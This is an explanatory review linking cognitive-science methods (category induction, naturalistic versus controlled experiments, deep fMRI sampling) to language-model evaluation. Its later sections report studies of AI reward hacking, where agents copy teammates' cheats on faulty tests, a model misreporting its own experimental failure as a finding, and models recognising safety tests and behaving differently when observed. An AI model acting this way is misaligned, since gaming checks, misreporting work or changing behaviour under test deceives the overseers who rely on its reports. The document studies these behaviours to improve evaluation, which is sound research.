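The models did develop this preference. They gave the highest probability to facts they had read, a lower one to the partner's property, and the lowest to the controls. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference between the partner's property and the controls disappeared. This is the most convincing part of the experiment because it shows that the preference came from the shared properties, not from chance features of the names or sentences. The experiment also shows that ordinary next-token prediction is enough to produce category-based inference, without the kind of training on true and false statements that Misra and colleagues used.

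With a few exceptions, models that started from later checkpoints of ordinary pre-training gained a larger induction advantage from the same invented facts. Learning language in general seems to prepare a model to pick up new categories.

However, the induction advantage and the models' memory of the invented facts both faded within a few hundred steps after the facts stopped appearing in training. In another experiment, Sobotka and colleagues taught a model one tree, then a conflicting tree that regrouped the same entities. The model gradually lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than a model that had never seen the old grouping.

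### Finding the tree inside the model

As a language model processes a name, each of its layers turns the name into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Sobotka and colleagues compared the representations of the eight entities from a layer in the middle or later part of the model. The more properties two entities shared, the more alike their representations were.

The researchers then tried to rebuild the tree from the representations. Their method divides the eight entities into pairs so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. It then joins the pairs into fours in the same way, and the fours into one tree. It produced exactly the right tree for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, and a nearly right one for the Pythia model with 160 million. It failed on both models before they were given the invented facts.

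This is less impressive than reconstructing a tree from nothing, because the method always groups entities into pairs, then fours, then eight, and only had to determine which ones belong together. Even so, there are 315 possible trees of this shape, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But the model may not use the tree that researchers recover from it, just as a monkey's choice may not depend on a signal found in its neurons. To test whether the model uses the tree, researchers would have to alter the representations and see whether the induction advantage changed.

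### Do larger models generalise less?

With the same invented facts and the same number of steps, larger models had a smaller induction advantage, although they usually do better on tests. Among the Pythia models the smallest did best, and the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights did better than the one with 7 billion.

Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise each fact separately, and so gain little from learning which entities belong together. A small model may lack the capacity to do this, or may learn the facts too slowly, so storing what the members of a category have in common may be more efficient. If so, larger models should memorise faster and generalise more slowly, as the larger Pythia models did.

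The explanation is still a hypothesis, because faster memorisation and weaker generalisation could both result from something else that changes with size. Each model also kept its original learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step, so size may not have been the only difference. A better test would be to slow down memorisation in a large model and check whether its induction advantage grew. Developers also usually train larger models on more data, and nobody yet knows whether the effect would persist with more data.

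*LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) examined model size differently, using mostly familiar categories. People know that airplanes are fast and that red airplanes are too, but that airplanes with broken engines are not. The researchers took 199 such category and feature pairs and measured how strongly models predicted the feature in different contexts. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion.

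An irrelevant detail such as "red" should leave the probability of "fast" roughly unchanged. The smallest model passed this test in 71 per cent of cases, and some of the larger ones passed in more than 95 per cent. A helpful detail, such as strong engines, should make "fast" more probable than in the plain sentence. The smallest model passed this second test in 82 per cent of cases, but the largest ones passed in about half, the rate expected by chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that the larger models had memorised the plain statement.

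The two trends may be the same trend. A model passes the first test as long as it gives the feature at least about as high a probability in the plain sentence as in the one with the irrelevant detail. A model that always gave the feature a higher probability in the plain sentence would pass that test and fail the other, so the rise to 95 per cent is weak evidence that larger models generalise better.

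Mun and colleagues produced this pattern deliberately. They trained a model with 68 million weights on simple stories about two invented categories, one of them the fast "pezzdens". When the stories only repeated the plain statement, the model passed the first test 90 per cent of the time and the second 3 per cent. A mixture of plain statements, examples, exceptions and explanations gave the best overall score, though only 51 per cent. Repetition can therefore make a small model rigid. The effect in large models is less clear, because most of the correlations between their training data and their scores were weak.

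No model in either family was good at telling a doubtful claim from a contradictory one. "Slow airplanes are fast" should be less probable than "airplanes with broken engines are fast", but the models ranked such pairs correctly in only 10 to 24 per cent of cases. Perhaps "slow" makes "fast" more probable because the two words often occur together.

### When the prompt and the training disagree

So far the models had learned the new property through training, but users mostly supply new information in the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues therefore trained two models with 1 billion weights on only the shared properties and gave the probe and control properties in the prompt. The models still preferred to extend the probe to the partner. They had learned the categories from training and could apply them to a property that first appeared in the prompt.

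The researchers then wrote prompts that grouped the entities differently. As the examples were repeated, the models began to follow the grouping in the prompt instead of the one in their weights. A few repetitions could outweigh thousands of training steps. This is useful when a user wants to correct an outdated classification, but a misleading prompt could override a correct one just as easily.

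In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) also compared prompts with training, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the important words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short documents about the categories. They then either put a sample of the documents in the model's prompt or fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a limited set of material.

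It was generally better at drawing conclusions from the prompt, such as reversing "gruds are a type of abmes" to get "abmes include gruds", or combining "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" to get "gruds are rony". Both are deductions, which are certain if the statements in the prompt are true, whereas extending a property from robins to sparrows is a guess.

The hardest questions were about categories for which the documents stated only the larger category they belonged to. The model had to infer everything else, much like someone who knows only that an unfamiliar animal is a marsupial, and having the documents in the prompt barely helped. Lampinen and colleagues had more success when they asked a model to work out the documents' implications in advance and added these to the fine-tuning data. In many cases, the fine-tuned model then did better than the one with the documents in its prompt.

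### From small models to frontier systems

Gemini 1.5 Flash is now several generations old, and the Pythia models that learned the eight entities are much smaller than today's leading systems. The Pythia models also had no post-training, and the researchers measured their next-token probabilities instead of asking them questions. A frontier model that reasons in writing might work out that two things belong together, and so answer well even if its induction advantage was small. We therefore can't infer from the Pythia models that the largest current systems are poor at category-based inference.

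The invented world is also simpler than the real one. Each entity has one place in the tree, there are no exceptions, and the same grouping is right for every property. A real wombat is a marsupial, a burrowing animal and a plant-eater, and the relevant category depends on whether the question is about its pouch, its claws or its diet. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or messier tree to weaken the effect without reversing it, but they have not tested this. Their experiment also does not show how a model would extend a property when categories overlap.

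Their facts also appeared in every batch of training data, which made them far more regular than rare facts in ordinary text. When the researchers spread them more thinly, the models failed to learn even the facts. The researchers also tested the smaller Pythia model with much larger batches, in which the invented facts made up only about 0.1 per cent of the tokens. It still preferred the partner's property, but took longer to develop the preference.

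### From words to pictures

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so researchers can use them to test recognition and category-based inference together. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeats a 2002 experiment with these models. Children and adults in the original experiment learned that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had a new property, then saw a picture of a bear and judged whether it had the property too. They were most confident after "all bears" and least confident after "some bears".

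The researchers first checked whether ten models could recognise the things in the pictures and understood "all" and "some". Several tended to answer "no" when asked whether all the objects in a scene had a particular colour, even when they did. Only two models, the Qwen3-VL versions with 4 and 8 billion weights, passed both checks well enough to be tested further. These two then showed the same order of confidence as people, both with pictures and with text alone.

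Padmanabhan and colleagues used only categories that both models had recognised perfectly in the earlier check. This was sensible because a model that can't recognise a bear might answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to inference, but it limits the result to easy pictures and two of the ten models. Sentences with different meanings formed separate clusters in the larger model's representations, even when the researchers varied the wording. They did not test whether this separation affects the model's answers.

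In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can apply a category to pictures when it has learned the category only from text. They joined an image model trained only on images to a language model trained only on text. They then trained only the connection between the two, using questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" In the strictest version, no training question named a broad category such as "bird".

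The combined model still detected birds in new pictures better than chance. When the researchers replaced the language model with an untrained one, performance fell close to chance, so the information that crows are birds must have come from text.

Xu and colleagues then scrambled the labels. In one version the model learned to call kayaks crows and hummus cardinals. If it had simply been applying a rule that crows are birds, it should have reported birds in these pictures too, but it did no better than chance. When they mixed up labels only within a category, so that penguins became crows and eagles became cardinals, the model did almost as well as with the correct labels.

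In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped the names of whole categories of similar visual variety, so that pictures of school supplies had the names of birds and vice versa. The model with the swapped names scored 51.5 on a measure of accuracy where chance was 34.7. A comparison model with the correct names scored 57.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Similarity among the pictures in a category may therefore matter more than whether they match the category's name.

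## What do lifelike tests reveal that simple ones miss?

Sobotka and colleagues could trace their models' preferences to shared properties because they had invented every name and property involved. Much of psychology and neuroscience relies on similar control. Experimenters vary one thing, keep everything else constant, and assume that their findings will also apply in ordinary life, where the other things vary too.

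When brain-imaging researchers began to use films and stories, they hoped to confirm models they had built in controlled experiments. Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson argue in *Keep it real* (2020) that in many cases those models explained little of the variation in brain activity outside the experiment they came from.

One example is the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Hubel and Wiesel showed anaesthetised cats edges at different angles and found that neurons there respond to angle in an orderly way. Researchers expected to build a complete model of early vision by adding one visual feature at a time. But later work found that neurons in this area respond quite differently to natural scenes. Nastase and colleagues quote an estimate that researchers understand only 10 to 20 per cent of how the area works under normal conditions, though this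 is an expert's judgement, not a measurement.

Models can fail like this when causes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Suppose a growl makes people much warier of a loose dog but has no effect if the dog is behind a fence. Researchers who show people only fenced dogs will conclude that growls don't matter. If they test more people the same way, they will become more confident in that conclusion, even though it is wrong for loose dogs at the park.

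The psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that his colleagues sampled participants so that they could generalise to a population, but picked stimuli and tasks by hand. He called the usual approach systematic design and proposed replacing it with representative design, in which researchers sample from the situations the subject actually encounters and keep their natural frequencies and combinations.

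A systematic experiment on how people judge whether a dog is dangerous might vary size and growling independently, so that half the small dogs growl like large ones. A representative experiment would sample real encounters with dogs, in which size, sound and setting occur in their usual combinations. It would also need many encounters, because an experiment with only four dogs can hardly support a claim about dogs in general, even if it has a thousand participants and can support one about people.

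Isolating an ability can also make it look more separate than it is. In a standard test of working memory, participants hold an item in mind briefly and then match it. This separates remembering from seeing and deciding. But when people read a story, they have to combine each word with what came before, and brain areas at every level of processing seem to retain recent information. Nastase and colleagues therefore doubt that the usual distinction between memory systems and processing systems holds outside the laboratory.

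Supporters of lifelike tests also point to the success of machine learning. A face-recognition network learns from photographs with varied lighting, expressions and angles, and would fail badly if it had learned only from carefully matched portraits. This is a good argument for training on varied material, but it doesn't settle how to test, because the network may still be easiest to understand when tested with carefully matched photographs.

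### Behaviour that changes with the setting

Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, collect cases in which people and animals behave differently once the task becomes more lifelike. One case is the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch to divert it towards one person. When participants read about the dilemma, 40 per cent said they would pull the switch. In virtual reality, where they had to act it out, 55 per cent pulled it. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge. Of those who read about it, 10 per cent said they would push, but 65 per cent did so in virtual reality.

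On these figures, readers were much less willing to push a person than to pull a switch, while people in virtual reality were slightly more willing to push. A theory of moral choice based on the written answers would therefore be wrong about which action people in the virtual version were more willing to take. But the participants presumably knew that nobody would die, so that version may not show what people would do on a real bridge either.

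Animals and people can also learn faster or remember more in lifelike tasks. Mice choosing between two responses in a standard laboratory task typically need about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to learn it, and even then are right only about 67 per cent of the time. Mice free to explore a maze with 63 junctions learned an efficient route to a reward within hours, after finding the reward about ten times. In another experiment, people who searched for objects in a virtual home later remembered them better than people told to memorise them.

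Carvalho and Lampinen say the mice learned about 1,000 times faster in the maze, but they concede that a direct comparison of the rates may not mean much. A maze resembles a burrow, and mice may be better prepared for burrows than for arbitrary choices. Each of these comparisons changes several things at once. Virtual reality, for example, adds both vividness and the need to act, so the footbridge result shows that the setting matters but not which part of it.

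The best argument for lifelike tests is that they can separate explanations that simple ones can't. Earlier studies of how people reuse what they have learned about a place used worlds with about 13 locations. In a world that small, planning a new route takes so little effort that it looks the same as remembering one. In larger worlds, people reached nearby new goals successfully and quickly. A theory of pure planning predicted slow responses, and a theory of stored predictions could not explain the success. Carvalho and colleagues proposed instead that people rehearse possible detours in advance and save the results.

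Complex stimuli can also show that a theory is too vague. Researchers had long disagreed about whether people need the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, to spot the odd one out in a set of complex pictures, but different laboratories had meant different things by "complex". Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from the earlier experiments through a vision network. They found that people needed the lobe only for the sets in which the network could not find the odd picture.

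### Why keep controlled experiments?

In natural material, possible causes occur together, and computational controls can only partly separate them. If a brain area becomes active whenever a face appears in a film, it may be responding to the accompanying voice. The surest way to find out is to show the face in silence. Carvalho and Lampinen cite the vision scientists Rust and Movshon for the standard lesson that simplifying an experiment helps establish what causes what.

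Natural situations are also hard to repeat exactly. Nobody can have the same conversation twice, and a person who watches a film again remembers it from the first time. Without repetition, it is hard to tell whether a surprising response came from the situation or was noise.

Nastase and colleagues acknowledge that representative sampling gives little statistical power for rare events. This is a serious problem for safety, where the rare events are often the ones that matter. If an AI model does something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no example. To study that behaviour, a tester has to construct situations that provoke it, and then the sample no longer represents ordinary use.

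Nastase and colleagues would keep controlled experiments, but use them to test hypotheses drawn from natural behaviour. Carvalho and Lampinen would also keep simple tasks, and extend them in steps, either by widening the range of material or by adding a feature of ordinary life that might interact with what is being studied. The same model would have to predict behaviour at every step.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how strongly causes interact. If their effects add up, a researcher can measure each one separately and combine the results. This doesn't work if the causes interact strongly, and more experiments of the same kind won't reveal the problem, so someone has to check the combined results against natural behaviour.

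### Two models at work

Most tests of AI follow what Brunswik would have called systematic design. The designers of a benchmark choose a fixed set of tasks, usually ones that a computer can mark. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. By late 2026 its two top models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent on average and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

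Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had explained the method a month earlier in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The models do tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A model's score is the share of the criteria for human work that its output meets, and at 100 per cent Epoch would be willing to hand over the task. A manager would therefore still reject or send back work that scored 65 per cent.

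The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A benchmark that supplies a sound experiment and tests only the analysis would not expose this mistake.

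Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons benchmark scores and useful work diverge. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier AI systems rather than to compare AI with people. They favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark itself.

Averaging may be another reason. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the preceding versions of the two models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone Claude led by 167 to 164. Two models can have similar totals and different strengths, so some of the gap at work may already have been visible in simple tests. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because those earlier versions tied on Epoch's work tasks, at 65 per cent each.

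It is also unclear how far the 17-point gap would extend beyond Epoch. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, in which GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Both tests draw on real work, but Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation, whereas Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect the best models to matter most. Under Brunswik's principle, testers should sample situations representatively, but they still have to decide which situations the sample should represent.

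Results also depend on the scoring rule. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects such as animation, architecture and data analysis, and a project succeeds only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent when the index began. Partial credit would presumably have raised both figures considerably, as it does for Epoch's tasks.

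### A teammate's bad example

A model at work may also read what other models have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this affects reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

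When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

Part of the rise from 7 per cent came from the team instructions rather than from teammates. The instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, with an empty record, 30 out of 68 cheated. But in an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single one raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1.

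The "accepted" label may have worked as permission, or the teammate's code may have shown the agents how to pass a test that every honest solution failed. Vaid separated these explanations by keeping the code the same and changing the label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so permission matters. Most agents still copied the code, so the example itself must matter too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves.

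The models' weights never changed, so the influence had to come through the context. Some agents continued to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference was small (39 against 32 per cent). In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was labelled "accepted", cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem but disappeared on the second.

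Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this resistance to bad examples may not extend to Claude models in general.

Vaid's experiments are lifelike in one respect and tightly controlled in most others, much as Carvalho and Lampinen recommend. The experiments show that testing a model alone can miss a strong influence on its behaviour. They can't show how often this happens in practice, because every problem had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

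### When a model recognises a test

People in a scanner know they are in an experiment, but this may not much affect how their visual cortex responds to a film. In a safety test of an AI model, such knowledge can matter a great deal, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Researchers usually measure whether a model suspects it is being tested by counting how often its written reasoning mentions the possibility. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that in traditional alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of samples mentioned that the model might be in such a test. In real use, 0.018 per cent did, or fewer than one in 5,000. The rate in simulations of ordinary use was much closer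 to the rate in real use than to the rate in alignment tests.

Other measurements vary widely. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found rates below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, found very few mentions. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous tasks for models that control robots, the rate was 19 per cent when the model answered a single prompt and 6 per cent when it controlled a simulated robot and saw the results of its actions. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so these figures are weak evidence about models in general.

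A model may also recognise a test without any sign of this in its output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition inside six open models. They used a probe, a simple formula that scores how test-like a prompt is from the model's internal activity. At each model's best layer, the probe rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random user prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the prompts with the most test-like scores were barely more likely than others to produce outputs with such a sign.

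The probe's success doesn't prove that the models recognised the tests as tests, because the test prompts came from a benchmark for honesty and the others from real chats, and the two probably differ in style and subject. But the weak connection between internal activity and written output is a good reason not to treat a model's silence as evidence that it has noticed nothing. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model too often wrote about being tested. A model that noticed just as often but didn't write about it might have received a verdict.

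It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes what a model does. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may have prompted both suspicion and care. Experiments that intervene on the model can separate these possibilities, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such reasoning had at most a small effect on the answers of open models.

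Recognising a test can even make a model behave worse. One model in *SayDo* reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct response, then decided that it was probably meant to pour a liquid, and poured it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed an Anthropic model's attack on a real software project during a government test, distinguishes two beliefs that could bias results in opposite directions. A model may act more recklessly if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nobody can get hurt, so the test overestimates the danger. If it thinks someone is checking its behaviour, it may act more carefully, and the test then underestimates the danger.

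### Can more realistic scenarios help?

Testers often use another AI model to simulate the user and the surroundings. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), this simulator writes several possible next steps, revises them with feedback from a copy of the model under test, and continues with the one that looks most like real use. The researchers also ran the tested model inside software like that used for real coding work. Together, the two changes made the tests harder to distinguish from real use than either did alone.

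Some real requests look like tests, so test designers should not aim to remove all of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. The researchers took tasks from their own staff's use of a coding agent and also ran them in the test environment. If a task arouses suspicion in both settings, the test still represents real use, but if it does so only in the test environment, the environment needs work.

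People use "realism" to mean that a model believes a scenario, that the scenario resembles real use, or that the input is rich, with the detail of ordinary experience, such as sound, movement and events that respond to what the subject does. The first two differ because a scenario that convinces a model may be one that no user would produce.

A test can have any of these qualities without the others. The virtual footbridge was rich, but few people will ever face that choice, and the participants had no reason to believe that lives were at stake. Vaid's tests consisted of code and text, so they were not very rich, but they included a common feature of real work that single-agent tests leave out. The camera images in *SayDo* were not photorealistic, but the models' outputs rarely mentioned this.

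Which quality matters most depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to pet an animal that might be a wombat needs rich input. Epoch wanted to know whether a model could do its staff's work, so its tasks had to resemble that work. Whether the model believes it is being tested matters most for measuring propensity, which is how often a model tends to act in a certain way rather than what it can do. A model that broke rules only when it thought nobody was testing it would pass every test it recognised.

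## Why test a few individuals many times, and what is an individual when the subject is a model?

Many features vary together in naturalistic material, so researchers need a lot of data to separate their effects. Naselaris, Allen and Kay, in *Extensive sampling for complete models of individual brains*, give the example of a neuron that responds to yellow. Researchers who record its response to only a few pictures can easily conclude that it responds to bananas. Pictures of yellow taxis and green bananas would show which it is, but a collection of natural pictures probably has to be large to contain enough of both.

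With 100 hours of scanner time, researchers could scan 100 people for an hour each (wide sampling) or five people for 20 hours each (deep sampling). Traditional fMRI studies scan 10 to 20 people once each, which gives too little data to model any one brain in detail, so researchers usually average across people.

### What averaging hides

An average score can fail to describe any of the individuals tested. Suppose half the participants in an experiment discover a rule and classify every new item correctly, while the other half memorise examples and have to guess between two answers for each new item. The average score is 75 per cent, although nobody performs near that level.

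The same thing happens with maps of the brain. If everyone has a small patch of cortex that responds to faces, but its position varies by a few millimetres, the average map shows a wide, faint patch that no one has. Naselaris and colleagues argue that averaging tends to preserve only the simplest and coarsest patterns. In their view, adding people to a group average adds a kind of noise, which researchers can largely avoid by analysing each person separately.

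Short scans can also miss weak responses. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* describes a study in which a few people did a simple visual task for 100 runs each, spread over about ten sessions. When the researchers analysed the usual five to ten runs, only scattered parts of the brain seemed active. The active area generally grew as they included more runs, because more data allowed them to detect weaker responses. A map from a short scan therefore partly depends on how long the scan lasted. The weak responses may not matter much for the task, but a short scan can't show that they are absent.

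### Two deep datasets

In *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Allen, St-Yves and colleagues describe the Natural Scenes Dataset. Eight people looked at photographs of everyday scenes in 30 to 40 sessions over a year, for an average of 35.5 hours each. Each person was meant to see 10,000 pictures three times, including 1,000 that everyone saw and 9,000 that were different for each person. To keep participants attentive, the researchers asked them whether they had seen each picture before.

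Allen and colleagues could have used the same number of trials to show each person 30,000 pictures once. They wanted as many different pictures as possible, but they needed some repeats to distinguish the response to a picture from noise. They expected three showings of each picture to be enough because their scanner had an unusually strong magnet.

The Courtois Project on Neural Modelling (Courtois NeuroMod), in Montreal, has collected even more data per person. According to *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (St-Laurent, Pinsard and colleagues, 2026), it has about 200 hours of fMRI data from each of six people, including around 80 hours of video watching. The participants also played video games, listened to stories and did memory and language tasks, so researchers can build a model of someone's brain from one activity and test it on another. The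 film recordings were also used in a contest to predict brain responses, described in *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025). *Gamer in the scanner*, a study of the video-game recordings, reports that the tasks took place over six years and that not every participant completed all of them.

For the picture experiment, four of the six people saw up to 4,320 images from 720 categories, nearly all of them three times. That is less than half the number each person saw in the Natural Scenes Dataset, but all four saw almost the same images, so researchers can compare people image by image. *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes* (Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a compromise, with 30 people and 57,120 images.

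### The noise ceiling

The signal from a voxel differs each time a person sees the same picture. A model whose only input is the picture can't predict those differences. The noise ceiling is the largest share of the variation in a voxel's responses that such a model could explain.

Repeats make it possible to estimate the ceiling. The variance between viewings of the same picture gives the noise variance. Subtracting this from the total variance leaves the signal variance, which comes from differences between pictures. If researchers average n viewings of each picture, the ceiling is:

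noise ceiling = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n)

For a typical voxel in the visual cortex, Allen and colleagues found a ceiling of 36 per cent with three viewings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.60 between prediction and response. A model that reaches 0.60 predicts the voxel as well as any model could. The formula implies that the noise variance in this voxel is about 5.3 times the signal variance. The ceiling would be 16 per cent with one viewing and 65 per cent with ten.

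This calculation assumes that the signal depends only on the picture. But participants in both datasets recognised repeated pictures better than chance, so memory could make their response to a third viewing differ from their response to the first. The formula counts any such difference as noise.

The ceiling also depends on the person. The highest ceiling in any voxel ranged from 54 to 74 per cent across the four Courtois participants. St-Laurent and colleagues think the highest figure was partly due to that participant lying exceptionally still. A model might likewise predict one person's brain activity better than another's because that person moved less, so its score is hard to interpret without each person's ceiling.

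### Can a few people stand for everyone?

Naselaris and colleagues think that a complete model of one person's brain would come close to describing most others. The cortex maps the visual field in much the same way in everyone, and areas that respond most strongly to faces occur across people and even species. Once researchers had such a model, they would need fairly little data from a second or third person, only enough to check the model and adjust it for local differences.

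The choice of eight people was mostly practical. Showing every picture to one person would have taken eight years, and a year of regular scanning may be near the limit of what most people will tolerate. Testing eight people also gives some protection against chance findings. If an effect has no real direction, all eight will show it in the same direction only 0.8 per cent of the time. Agreement in six of the eight is weak evidence, because chance would produce at least that much agreement with a probability of 0.29. Naselaris and colleagues write that it would be statistically significant, with a probability of 0.031, but that is the figure for six out of six.

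Even perfect agreement among eight people doesn't show that everyone has a feature. If only 70 per cent of people had it, eight people chosen at random would all have it about 6 per cent of the time. Allen and colleagues scanned 14 people and, rather than choosing at random, invited the eight with the best data, judged by head movement, task performance and signal strength. This was sensible for measuring brain responses precisely, but people who can lie still and concentrate for hours may differ from others in ways that matter.

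A handful of participants is far too few to study how people differ. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, note that studies linking brain measurements to traits typically need thousands of people to be reliable. When they used 14-minute scans of 200 people to predict cognitive ability, predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.33. Scanning 3.5 times as many people raised the correlation to 0.45, while scanning the same people about four times as long raised it only to 0.40.

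Their mathematical model explains the difference. One part of the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of people, and another in proportion to 1/(N·T), where T is the scanning time per person. Adding people therefore reduces both parts, while scanning each person for longer reduces only the second. *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* warns that scanning a few people for a very long time is not the same as scanning many people briefly. But recruiting each person also costs money, and when Ooi and colleagues included that cost, they found that 30-minute scans were the most cost-effective on average, and 22 per cent cheaper than 10-minute ones.

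These results don't refute the case for deep sampling, because the two groups have different aims. Ooi and colleagues want to predict traits in new people, which requires a sample of many people. Naselaris and colleagues need many pictures instead, because they want to know how a brain responds to pictures in general.

### What counts as one subject in AI?

For a language model, it is less obvious what an individual is. Testing 256 agents that run on the same weights is more like holding 256 sessions with one person, who forgets everything in between, than like testing 256 people, because the agents all have the same training history. They may still behave differently because they have different contexts or because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. Each conversation could also be counted as an individual, since it normally starts without any memory of the others.

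For most questions about a released model, the best candidate for the individual is therefore a set of weights together with its settings, standing instructions and tools. Everyone who uses that release gets the same weights, so a tester who studies them closely is studying the system that people will use. In a neuroscience study, by contrast, eight volunteers have to stand in for billions of other people. Having few subjects is mostly not a problem for the tester, as long as the claim is about that release and the developer doesn't change it.

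A claim about a way of training models needs more than one training run, because a single run can't show whether a behaviour comes from the training recipe or from chance. A number called the random seed controls the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce different weights. This is why Sobotka and colleagues repeated their main experiments with new seeds.

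Even within one training run, the final weights are partly arbitrary. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that test scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. On 20 of 30 tasks, averaging scores over checkpoints improved predictions of a model's score from those of smaller models. This averaging doesn't account for variation between runs, because all the checkpoints come from the same run.

The broadest candidate for an individual is a whole family of models, such as Claude or GPT. Its members share a developer and often much of their training method, but they can behave very differently, as Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.5 did when their teammates cheated. Models from different developers aren't fully independent. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, suspects that current models are relatively similar because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Agreement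 among ten models may therefore be weaker evidence about future models than ten independent confirmations would be.

Each kind of repetition supports a different claim:

| What the tester repeats | What stays the same | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, in fresh conversations | Weights, settings and prompt | How often this model does something in this situation |
| The test, with new prompts of the same kind | Weights and settings | How this model behaves across such situations |
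| Training, with new seeds | Data and training method | Whether the method reliably produces the behaviour |
| The test, on other models | Prompts | How widely the behaviour occurs among models |

### Reruns or new items?

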